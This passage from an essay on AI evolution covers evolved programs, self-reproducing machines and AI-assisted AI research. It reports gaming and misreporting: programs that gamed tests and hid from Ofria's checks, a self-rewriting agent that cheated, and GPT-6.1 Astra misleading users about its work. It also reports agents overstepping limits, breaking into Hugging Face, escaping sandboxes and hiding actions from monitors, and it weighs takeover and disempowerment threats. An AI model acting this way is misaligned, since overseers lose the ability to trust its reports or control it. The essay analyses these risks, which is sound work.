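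Nobody intended Tierra to produce parasites, and its programs were far too simple to have motives. Tierra is therefore good evidence that blind selection can quickly produce selfishness, in the biologist's sense, in software with no intelligence. It is weaker evidence about commercial AI, because no program in Tierra had to be useful to anyone. The parasites also did not take over, because they could not reproduce without hosts. Tierra's programs stopped becoming more complex fairly soon, so random changes of this kind seem unlikely ever to lead to anything like a scheming agent. Language models that propose useful changes to code would be a much better source of variation.

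When people do set a goal, evolved programs tend to fail by exploiting the test for that goal, rather than by exploiting one another as the parasites did. *The artificial life lesson*, by adaptivesoftware, describes GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolutionary search. When used to fix a program that sorted lists, GenProg produced one that returned an empty list, which passed the test because nothing in the list was out of order. In another case, the test compared the program's output with a file of correct answers, and GenProg produced a program that deleted the file and so got a perfect score.

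The computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying programs that copied themselves and wanted to prevent mutations from making them copy faster. He tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The population still got faster, because programs had evolved that recognised the inputs used in the test and held back from copying while it lasted. When Ofria changed the inputs to make the test harder to recognise, programs evolved that held back from copying at random, which gave them some chance of passing.

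Deception built up under selection among Ofria's programs while he was trying to prevent it, which Boudry and Friederich doubted anyone had reason to expect. But Ofria had less control than a breeder, because the programs copied themselves and he could only delete the ones he caught. AI developers, by contrast, choose what to copy.

### Breeding for intelligence

In April 2026 Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, argued in *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution* that even a breeder's control might not last. They define evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from open competition. Boudry and Friederich had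 made nearly the same distinction between domesticated and feral AI.

Müller and his co-authors disagree with them about how reassuring domestication is. People bred sheep for wool and maize for bigger cobs, and neither trait helps the organism escape human control. AI developers, however, select for cognitive capacity, which means "closing the very gap that enables human control", according to a sentence from the paper that Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*.

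Whether breeding for one trait damages another depends on how the two are connected, as with the beaks whose width changed although nobody had selected for it. Animal breeding gives some reason for optimism. Shepherds bred border collies to be both clever and obedient. From 1959, the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred only the tamest foxes on his farm in Siberia, and after a few dozen generations most of the young sought human company. But shepherds were always much cleverer than their dogs, and the foxes did not know what Belyaev was selecting for, whereas an AI that has read about safety tests may well know what they are for.

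Boudry offers chess computers as a counterexample. For decades programmers have selected chess programs for greater ability, and the programs now far outplay the best humans without having become any harder to control. This is good evidence that ability does not automatically bring a desire for power. However, skill at chess does not help a program get out of a computer, while the ability to write software and find security flaws does, and customers pay for that ability.

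*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that an organism can manipulate us without being intelligent. The rabies virus spreads by changing the behaviour of the mammals it infects. AI could also evolve faster than a virus, because it can inherit acquired improvements and does not have to wait for a lucky mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this with bacteria that pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from quite different lineages. A language model could work out what else it needed to survive, then find the code and add it.

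### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry replied in a commentary in the same journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and at greater length in his essay. He agrees that blind evolution of AI would be dangerous, but thinks it is much further off than Müller and his colleagues suggest. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered him on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry*.

One dispute is over what counts as a breeder. Müller and colleagues objected that when anyone can download and modify a model, hobbyists, rivals and criminals all take part in selection, which looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry replies that dogs and medieval crops also had thousands of breeders with different tastes, and that this variety makes it less likely that every lineage will become selfish. Boudry is partly right, but different breeders can still favour the same trait. People who want a programmer,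 a stock trader or a companion may all prefer a system that doesn't keep stopping to ask permission. Boudry also points out that if a company selects a chatbot for its power to keep people hooked, the harm comes from human greed, as it did with cigarettes. The chatbot is just as harmful even if the company is to blame.

A second issue is how well control works if it is imperfect. Müller and colleagues argue that any control that falls short of perfect will favour whatever evades it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. A small calculation shows both what is right about this and what it leaves out. Suppose that docile systems leave one copy each per generation. Selfish systems would leave 1.1, but developers catch and delete 90% of those that are openly selfish and 45% of those that behave well during tests. The numbers of copies that remain are

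1.1 × 0.10 = 0.11 for the open ones and
1.1 × 0.55 ≈ 0.61 for the concealed ones.

Concealment helps selfish systems so much that almost all the selfish survivors are soon deceivers. But deceptive and openly selfish systems are both becoming rarer relative to docile ones. The deceivers gain on the docile systems only if developers catch fewer than one in eleven deceivers. If developers caught just 5%, the deceivers would leave 1.045 copies each, and the ratio of deceivers to docile systems would double in about 16 generations. The outcome therefore depends on how large the advantage of selfishness is compared with the rate of detection, and nobody has measured either. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) similarly treats control as a penalty on the number of copies that self-directed systems can make, and notes that some systems might merely appear aligned or copy themselves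 through channels that people do not control.

Detection is difficult partly because developers judge complex systems mainly by what they do. Müller and colleagues call such judgements "phenotypic", borrowing biologists' word for an organism's observable traits, and warn that they can miss rare disasters. If a model does something catastrophic once in a million tasks, 10,000 tests have only a 1% chance of revealing it. Customers who then give it a hundred million tasks should expect about a hundred catastrophes. Dog breeders have the same problem, but one bad dog can do only limited damage and does not have a million identical copies. Boudry's essay does not address this objection. Developers can partly answer it by studying what happens inside a model. These methods are improving but still reveal only part of what a model will do.

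Boudry argues that when today's models deceive, they are mostly continuing a story. If researchers describe a situation in which an AI would lie, the model lies, just as it would declare its love in a romance. For deception to evolve, he argues, deceptive systems would have to outcompete honest ones over many generations, whereas AI companies retrain models that deceive. Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives an AI leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training, and that the AI could use this leverage to gain further abilities, including the ability to make copies of itself that vary. Boudry better explains where the behaviour came from, but his opponents are right that knowing its origin doesn't help the people deceived. Retraining also removes only the deception that somebody has noticed.

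Müller and colleagues cited the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves, as a step toward an ecosystem. Boudry replies that its creators chose the tests that decided which agents had descendants, and that none of the agents reproduced in the wild. This is correct, although one agent cheated on a test. In their reply, Müller and colleagues point instead to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, but admit that this ability did not evolve.

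They had also warned of a "Wuhan moment" for AI. Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had long been under selection in wild animals, while AI has always been domesticated. They reply that they meant that the routes by which such a virus could reach people were known before the pandemic, and that stricter rules could have narrowed them. That is a reasonable point about regulation, but it doesn't answer Boudry's point about evolution.

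Boudry thinks it plausible that some AIs will eventually go feral, by accident or because somebody releases them. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. He also notes that parasites and predators seldom wipe out the species they live on. This is usually true of species that have evolved together. But after the brown tree snake reached Guam in the 1940s, it wiped out most of the island's native forest birds, which had no defences against it. Hendrycks compares AI to this kind of invasive species. Boudry's better argument is that well-behaved AIs would help us hunt down the feral ones, whereas the birds of Guam could not hunt down the snakes.

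Finally, Müller and colleagues appeal to precaution in their reply, quoting the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which uncertainty about a threat of serious or irreversible damage is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures. They go further than the declaration when they say that the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. The declaration asks for cost-effective measures, which leaves room to compare the cost of a restriction with how much danger it would remove. The practical difference may be small in this case, because Boudry also thinks that AIs that replicate themselves in the wild should probably be banned.

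### Words and facts

Part of this dispute is about the words "natural" and "selfish". Hendrycks and his critics agree about what companies do, and whether selection by a company counts as "natural" depends on the definition. Boudry and Friederich call an agent selfish in the literal sense only if it wants to continue existing regardless of what its designers want. A video app that keeps teenagers awake is selfish by Hendrycks's definition but not by theirs, though the harm to the teenagers is the same either way. The wording matters only when someone switches between the two meanings, for instance by observing that AI already behaves selfishly in Hendrycks's sense and concluding that it will fight to survive.

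The line between breeder and ecosystem could become a matter of fact rather than definition. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call the distinction useful but object that it has no measurable thresholds. One could measure, for example, the share of a system's copies that were made without a person deciding to make them. That share is presumably close to zero for commercial models, and it was nearly 100% for the programs in Tierra.

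Other disagreements are already about facts, although there is little evidence. One is whether customers and courts will punish harmful AI as passengers punished unsafe airlines. Another is whether training models to be more capable makes them harder to control. Developers could study this by measuring how capable and how controllable many models are.

It is also unclear how long good behaviour would last after people lost control of replication. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* raises the same question about this loss of control, which it calls decoupling. A reader of Boudry's essay remarked that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because their ancestors were pets, and suggested that feral AI might also keep much of its training. But dingoes descend from domestic dogs that reached Australia at least 3,000 years ago, and most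 of them now keep well away from people. A feral AI would start with the dispositions its developers had given it, but would keep them only as long as they did not interfere with copying.

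## Machines that make other machines

To spread without people, a feral AI would have to make more of itself. Machines already take part in making machines, but this can mean four different things:

1. Tool-making: a machine makes parts for another machine. RepRap, a 3D printer from the University of Bath, printed about half of the parts for a copy of itself in 2008, not counting nuts and bolts. People bought the motors and electronics and put the copy together.
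2. Self-copying: a program puts another copy of itself on a computer that already exists, as computer viruses do.
3. Successor design: an AI system helps to design and train the system that will replace it.
4. Full reproduction: a machine makes another complete machine from raw materials, and the new machine can do the same.

A machine can copy itself, build hardware or design a better successor without doing the other two. A computer virus that has spread to a million machines has not built any computers, and an AI system that designs a better successor may leave no copies of itself.

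### Von Neumann's automaton

John von Neumann worked out the logic of full reproduction before anyone knew how cells do it. He explained his scheme in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, which were published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966). He imagined a machine, or automaton, floating in a large container among an unlimited supply of simple parts. The parts came in about a dozen kinds, including girders, switches, "muscles" that contract, and devices that weld parts together or cut them apart. If the parts were as complicated as whole organisms, he said, there would be nothing left to explain, and if they were single atoms, the problem would become one of physics. He left the question of how to supply energy for later.

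The automaton consists of three units and a description:

- The constructor, A, builds any machine whose description it receives, and uses up the description as it works.
- The copier, B, copies any description without following it.
- The controller, C, switches the other two on and off.
- The description is a chain of parts that stores instructions in code, like a punched tape. φ(X) stands for the description of a machine X.

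Suppose that the three units carry the description of themselves, φ(A + B + C). They can then reproduce in three steps:

1. C makes B turn the description into three copies.
2. C makes A build a new A + B + C, which uses up one copy.
3. C attaches the second copy to the new machine and cuts it loose. The parent keeps the third.

There are now two complete automata. Von Neumann's version made only two copies of the description, which left the parent without one. His editor, Arthur Burks, pointed out that making a third copy solves this.

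Von Neumann's automaton can copy itself without needing an endless series of descriptions because it uses the same chain in two ways. A follows the chain, while B copies it without following it. If the chain had to describe itself as well as the rest of the machine, it would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, calls the chain's double use the key to avoiding this paradox. A manual for building a workshop could work in the same way. Its last line could tell the builder to photocopy the manual and leave the copy in the new workshop, so the manual would not need to reproduce all its own pages inside itself.

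The scheme also explains how changes pass to later generations. Suppose the description includes a lamp, which plays no part in reproduction. If a random change in the description turns a green lamp into a red one, the offspring gets a red lamp and a copy of the altered description, so its own offspring will have red lamps too. If someone breaks the parent's lamp instead, the offspring still gets a working one. A random change to the instructions for A, B or C usually leaves the offspring sterile.

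Von Neumann wanted the definition of self-reproduction to include this ability to pass on changes. Otherwise, growing crystals would count, since they also make more of the same structure. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he was looking for what evolution requires, which is more than replication.

Living cells use DNA in the same two ways, so Gabora counts genes as a self-assembly code. In an interview recorded by Web of Stories, the biologist Sydney Brenner said that von Neumann was right on a point that the physicist Erwin Schrödinger got wrong. Schrödinger wrote in 1944 that chromosomes contain both the plan of an organism and the means of carrying it out, but DNA can't carry out the plan without the machinery of a cell.

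### A threshold of complexity

Von Neumann concluded that automata below a critical size can make only simpler ones, while those above it can make others as complicated as themselves or more so, in a process that can become "explosive". He was trying to reconcile two opposite claims that both seem obvious. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, which suggests that machines can only make things simpler than themselves, yet simple organisms have had far more complicated descendants. He guessed that the critical size would be in the millions of parts for automata built from a dozen or two kinds of simple part. He admitted that he could not define complication, by which he meant roughly the ability to do difficult things.

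Copying alone requires much less. In the 1980s Christopher Langton described a small pattern on a simulated grid that reproduces itself but cannot build anything else. Pesavento (1995), in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, cites this work as showing that a self-reproducing machine does not have to be a universal constructor. The threshold therefore matters for increasing complexity rather than for copying.

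Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, suggest that a similar threshold applies to AI that improves itself. They argue that a system can keep improving without outside help only if it can form and use an adequate description of its own workings, an ability they call introspection. They find that current language models have this ability only in part, and observe that most self-improving systems level off quickly and depend on tests that people wrote.

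The second observation is better supported than the proposed explanation. Organisms became more complicated over billions of years without understanding their own genes, because the environment tested the changes. Accurate measurement can largely replace understanding, as it did in the wheel experiment, so an AI system might also improve for a long time with little introspection. Zhang and colleagues allow for this by making their claim only about complete autonomy.

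Training also gets around von Neumann's first intuition. A simple training program needs only a few hundred lines of code, but it produces billions of weights that nobody described in advance. The extra complexity comes from the data, which may be human writing or millions of simulated games. A successor's abilities may therefore depend more on the data it can learn from than on how complicated its maker is.

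### A factory on the Moon

Von Neumann's automaton had an unlimited supply of parts. In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group at the University of Santa Clara considered what a self-reproducing factory would need if it had to make its own. The group proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon. Robots would dig up lunar soil, chemical plants would extract useful elements from it, workshops would make and assemble parts, and sunlight would provide the power. The seed would build a second factory in about a year. If every factory built another each year, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them after ten years.

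The main difficulty was what the group called closure. The factory has to make every kind of part it contains, in sufficient numbers and fast enough. A machine that makes ball bearings may contain ball bearings, motors and a computer, so the factory also needs machines to make those, which contain parts of their own. The group thought a lunar factory might reach 90 to 96% closure. The rest, such as microchips and precision instruments, would come from Earth as "vitamin parts".

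Each factory would need 4 to 10 tons of these parts from Earth, or roughly 4,000 to 10,000 tons for the 1,023 new factories. Whoever supplied this small share could stop the whole process by withholding it. Nobody has built such a factory. The group expected microchips to be the hardest parts to make on the Moon, and microchips are also what AI depends on most.

### The making of an AI model

AI companies are engaged in successor design, with people and machines sharing the work as follows:

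| Step | What machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Suggest experiments and run them | Choose which problems matter and which results to trust |
| Code | Write most of it at some companies | Set tasks and review the results |
| Data | Filter text, write and grade training examples | Wrote most of the original text, choose sources, supply expert examples |
| Training run | Adjust the weights, help to trace faults | Decide on the size and cost, supervise the run |
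| Testing | Run tests and score many of them | Decide what to test and how much risk to accept |
| Release | Install the model on servers and screen requests | Decide when to release it and to whom |
| Chips | Help to lay out circuits, then etch and inspect them | Design the chips, build and maintain the factories |
| Power | Balance supply and demand | Build power stations and lines, grant permits |
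| Money | Do work that customers pay for | Invest, lend, buy and sign contracts |

The most detailed figures on code and ideas come from Anthropic, which is reporting on its own product. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* stated that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines per day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

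Machines have made the most progress where someone has already set the goal. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude made the program about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. In another experiment, AI agents studied how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They tried to close a known gap between the result with weak supervision and the best possible result. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours. But people had chosen the problem and how to score it, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

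Anthropic also tested judgement, using 129 moments at which its researchers had made a poor choice. Its best model proposed a better next step in 64% of these cases, according to another Claude model that could see how each session had ended. Selecting moments when the researchers had chosen poorly made it easier for the model to do better. In 127 cases where the researcher's choice had been good, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The division of labour is similar outside the company. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 programming sessions and found that people usually decided what to do and Claude usually decided how.

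In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development is automated. The scale runs from level 0, with no AI involved, to level 5, with no person involved. At level 4, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading", the model does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None of it had reached level 5. A system at that level would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution by itself, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*.

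On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the priorities. *Help Net Security* reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

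Both companies have a commercial interest in these claims, and outsiders cannot easily check them. Anthropic's own models rated the work for its index. Staff surveys are also unreliable. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, found that the report's survey was weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may not have become better at judging how much the tools help.

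Machines contribute much less to the physical steps. AlphaEvolve, which runs on Google's Gemini models, sped up one important calculation in their training by 23%. AI was improving the making of its own successors, but this shortened training by only 1%. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and it uses parts from thousands of suppliers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

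### Whether the process can sustain itself

If AI helps to build better AI, which then helps even more, progress could keep speeding up. People call this recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about what the term requires. According to a METR note (2026) by two members of Cunningham's group, some use it for any such feedback, while others reserve it for fully autonomous improvement or for faster-than-exponential growth.

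Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, therefore ask a narrower question. Would AI progress continue to accelerate if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing? In a simplified form of their model, it would if

r × e × k > 1.

Here r is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency rises when research effort rises by 1%. Efficiency doubles when training a model of the same ability takes half as much computing. The second factor, e, is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability. The third, k, is the number of index points added by a gain in efficiency.

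Cunningham and colleagues take r to be about 1 because, in past data, efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put k at about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The condition then requires e to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point would have to make research about 15% more productive.

One estimate of the actual gain compares Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude now made them four times as productive. If the older model had given no help, productivity rose with each point by a factor of the sixteenth root of 4, about 1.09, or 9%. At that rate, an initial improvement leads to a second about 56% as large as the first, then a third about 32% as large as the first, and so on, with the total levelling off at about 2.3 times the initial improvement.

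This result depends heavily on uncertain numbers. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold each year, not threefold. With the other numbers unchanged, that would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, which is less than the estimated gain. But they think the fourfold productivity estimate is very likely too high. If AI only doubled productivity, the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, each point was worth about 4%. The calculation also averages over more than a year, while the benefit per point appears to be rising. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used by AI for internal programming had grown a hundredfold in six months.

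Even if the process began to sustain itself, it could stall. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 20% at their old speed, the work as a whole would go only five times as fast. Anthropic has already run into this limit, since it now produces code faster than people can review it. Computing power could be another limit, because better ideas do not provide more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs. AI might also improve quickly at tasks that software can check, such as making programs faster, without improving much at anything else. The METR note nevertheless says that none of the evidence for such limits is overwhelming, and that nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

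The time between generations matters too. Suppose each AI system is twice as capable as the last and takes six months to build. Capability then grows fourfold every year, which is very fast but never becomes infinite. To reach infinity within a year, the second generation would have to take three months, the third six weeks, and so on toward zero. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, shows that growth toward infinity in a finite time always requires the time between generations to shrink rapidly toward zero. That is hard to imagine because training runs and chip factories take time, but a fourfold increase each year would be enough to cause trouble.

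### AI systems that copy themselves

AI systems can copy themselves without any of this progress in design. In one of the controlled tests that Müller and colleagues cited against Boudry, they did so without being explicitly told to. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that success rates on its tests of the skills needed for self-copying had risen steeply since 2023. It also said that it had seen no spontaneous attempts and that an attempt was unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. More capable models have since appeared, so this judgement may be out of date.

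In von Neumann's terms, a file of model weights is a description, and the computer's operating system is the copier. There is no constructor, because running a model does not produce another computer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that copying a file is not self-reproduction in the full sense. They are right, but a measles virus also relies on a cell's machinery to copy it and is still harmful. The practical risk depends on how easily a copy can find a suitable host. A small computer virus can run on almost any machine, whereas the largest AI models need expensive equipment. Relatively few owners have that equipment, and because they pay for its electricity, they have reason to notice what is running on it.

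### A successor designed by a machine

Of the four kinds of machine production, tool-making is routine, and self-copying is possible on computers that people maintain. Successor design is under way but incomplete, because people choose the goals and decide what to release, although AI does much of the work. Full reproduction does not exist, because people and their industries make nearly all the hardware that AI models run on. This is far more help than the bee gives the clover in Butler's example.

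If Claude designed its successor without help, and nobody at Anthropic understood the result, the successor would no longer be cultural in the sense of being built by people. But human writing would still have shaped its weights, and its design would build on methods that Claude had learned from people. A novel by a machine that had read thousands of human novels would belong to human culture in much the same way.

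A harder case is a successor that uses a learning method invented by another machine and learns only from simulated worlds, as AlphaZero learned from games against itself. It would contain no human writing, and its only link to people would be that they were among the causes of its existence. Human culture could still shape it strongly if people wrote the tests that determined which designs to keep. If machines wrote those tests too, the successor would be a product of human culture only by descent, as dingoes are a product of dog breeding.

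## What follows for human control

It seems natural that humans control machines, since machines come from human culture. The computer scientist Arthur Samuel, who had written a program that learned to play draughts and could beat him, argued along these lines in 1960. He was replying to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. Wiener had warned in *Science* that learning machines might act too fast for their makers to correct them. The makers might understand what a machine was doing only after it had finished, so they had better be sure they gave it the purpose they really wanted. Samuel answered in the same journal that a machine has no will, and that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in.

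In November 1988 a student named Robert Morris released a small program that he meant to spread quietly across the internet. It checked whether each computer was already running a copy. One time in seven it installed itself even if the computer reported a copy, so that nobody could keep it out with a false report. That was far too often, and copies piled up, slowing or crashing thousands of computers overnight. A friend sent out instructions for stopping the program, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late to help. Morris had written the program himself, and it had no will. Samuel was right about where a machine's behaviour comes from, but knowing that doesn't mean anyone can stop the machine in time.

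People can also lose control without any machine. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank run. If customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, each has a reason to withdraw money before the others do, and the withdrawals cause a failure that none of them wants. People also control some things that culture did not produce, such as the flow of a river they have dammed. Human origin is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for control. It does give people some means of controlling a machine, because they know something about how they built it and they supply its parts and power. Whether they can use these means depends on who has to act and how quickly.

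### Users, developers and societies

A person controls a tool if she can direct it, see what it is doing and stop it. A developer controls a line of models if it decides which ones to train, release, change and withdraw. A society controls a technology if its members can decide together how far to use it, and can later change their minds. The first two kinds of control can exist without the third. For example, drivers steer their cars and manufacturers decide on new models, but without any driver or manufacturer having decided it, people in many cities can hardly manage without a car even if they would rather not own one.

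Users had weak control over OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October 2026, but OpenAI had stronger control. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the model sometimes misled users about what it had done, continued tasks without checking with them, and used outside tools when that could be risky. People can't direct an assistant that misreports its own work. But OpenAI found the problem in its own tests and cancelled the release. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up much of this control, because it cannot recall the files that people have downloaded.

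### Whether anyone steers technology

Control by a society is the hardest kind to establish. In a 1954 book, published in English as *The Technological Society*, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued that nobody has it. He used the word "technique" for all efficient methods, from machinery to office management and propaganda. Once people know which method is the most efficient, he argued, they will adopt it, so they have no real choice. In his view, technique therefore develops by its own logic, and the people who seem to be in charge only carry out its next step.

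The political theorist Langdon Winner examined this idea in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He was less fatalistic than Ellul, but he agreed that large technical systems often develop in ways their builders did not intend. Each decision has unplanned effects, which become the conditions for the next decision. He also described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the means they have. For example, a clinic whose booking software allows only ten-minute appointments may come to regard ten minutes as the right length for a consultation.

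Jedlička objects that views of this kind, which scholars call technological determinism, leave out what people do with inventions. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. One of his examples is the Gauge Act of 1846, with which the British Parliament settled a dispute between railway companies over track width. It is a modest example, because Parliament chose the width that already had about seven times as much track, although the wider one had done better in speed trials.

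Austria is a clearer case of refusal. By 1978 it had built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf on the Danube that was ready to start. In a referendum that November, 50.5% of voters rejected it. Parliament then banned the use of nuclear fission to generate electricity, and the plant has never run. Some people voted no mainly to hurt the chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, who had campaigned for a yes. Even so, a society turned down a finished technology that its government wanted, which should not happen if Ellul's theory is right.

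Austrians decided on a single nuclear plant on a single day. AI spreads through thousands of separate purchases and software updates, so there may be no comparable moment to refuse it. Austria's decision also had no effect on other countries' reactors, and in 1986 fallout from Chernobyl contaminated the country more heavily than most of western Europe. People can refuse particular technologies, even though nobody controls culture as a whole. For AI, much depends on whether a refusal would work if only some countries or companies took part.

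### The pauses of 2026

Events in 2026 gave some support to Wiener and some to his critics. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the website that hosts AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Wiener worried about this kind of delay. OpenAI has since installed monitoring software that should flag unusual behaviour within 15 minutes, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. That is much faster, but an agent that acts every ten seconds takes 90 actions in 15 minutes, and 500 such agents take 45,000.

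The company could also stop training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. In September it paused again, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI then set teams of agents to try to escape from its restricted environments, and some found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet and also hide from its monitors.

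Outsiders could not confirm all of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, had found several weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One of them could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers said on 22 October that they had not verified the repairs. OpenAI had shown that it could pause training, but it decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

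GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation needs a similar qualification, because OpenAI hopes to give its base model further reinforcement learning and reuse it for later members of the GPT-6 family. This is like deciding not to sell an animal but still breeding from it. Reusing the base model may be sensible if the deception came from the last stages of training, since the base model would not have it. But if the cause lies in the base model, later models could inherit the problem. OpenAI is still looking for the cause.

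The model's faults may also be connected with its strengths. It wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and gave up less readily on difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off, because the company wants a model that persists with hard tasks but stays within its limits. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. This fits the worry that selecting for ability can make a system harder to control. But it is a single case, and the published accounts give no measurements to separate the effect of persistence from that of other changes in training.

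Competition makes restraint harder. In February 2026, Semafor reported, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. A company can defend this rule by saying that if it stopped, a less careful rival would overtake it. But if every company adopted the rule, only a leader well ahead of the others would ever pause. No company would pause in a close race, when the temptation to take risks is strongest.

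Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, treated competition as the obstacle in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but coordination requires other companies and governments to agree.

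OpenAI's decisions show that a company can hold back while its rivals go ahead. Anthropic launched a new model, Sonnet 5.5, on the day news of the cancellation broke. But the cost to OpenAI was limited, because it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell and the September pause lasted only 11 days, which is a much easier test than a pause of a year would be.

### Losing control without a takeover

Many warnings about AI describe machines that seize power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if no machine tried to take it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

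1. Economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well at present, though far from perfectly.
2. One reason is that people vote, protest and choose what to buy. Another is that these systems need people. A government cannot wholly ignore its subjects if it depends on their taxes and on human soldiers and officials.
3. AI could do most of this work better or more cheaply, and competition would push companies and states to use it.
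4. Institutions would then have less reason to serve people, and people would have less power to correct them.
5. Trouble in one system would spread to the others. Companies that profit from AI could use their money to influence governments and public opinion, and so remove obstacles to using more of it.
6. In the end people could be unable to influence events or even to secure what they need to live.

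Each AI system might do exactly what its user asked throughout this process.

People might not notice their loss of influence at first, because their incomes could rise while it happens. Kulveit and colleagues note that wages have made up about 60% of the American economy for over a century. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which 60 go to workers. AI then raises production to 600 units, while the workers' share falls to 15%. Workers now receive 90 units, 50% more than before, but businesses have much less reason to care what they want because their share of total income is so much smaller. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It would become absolute if AI systems and their owners bid up the price of land and energy until ordinary people could not afford necessities.

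Kulveit and colleagues think that taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would not solve the problem. People would have money, but they would depend on payments from a state that no longer needed their taxes. They compare this with states that are funded by oil revenue and often give little weight to what their citizens want. The comparison is useful but does not show that this outcome is inevitable. Norway was already a democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it has remained one, although it also continued to tax its citizens.

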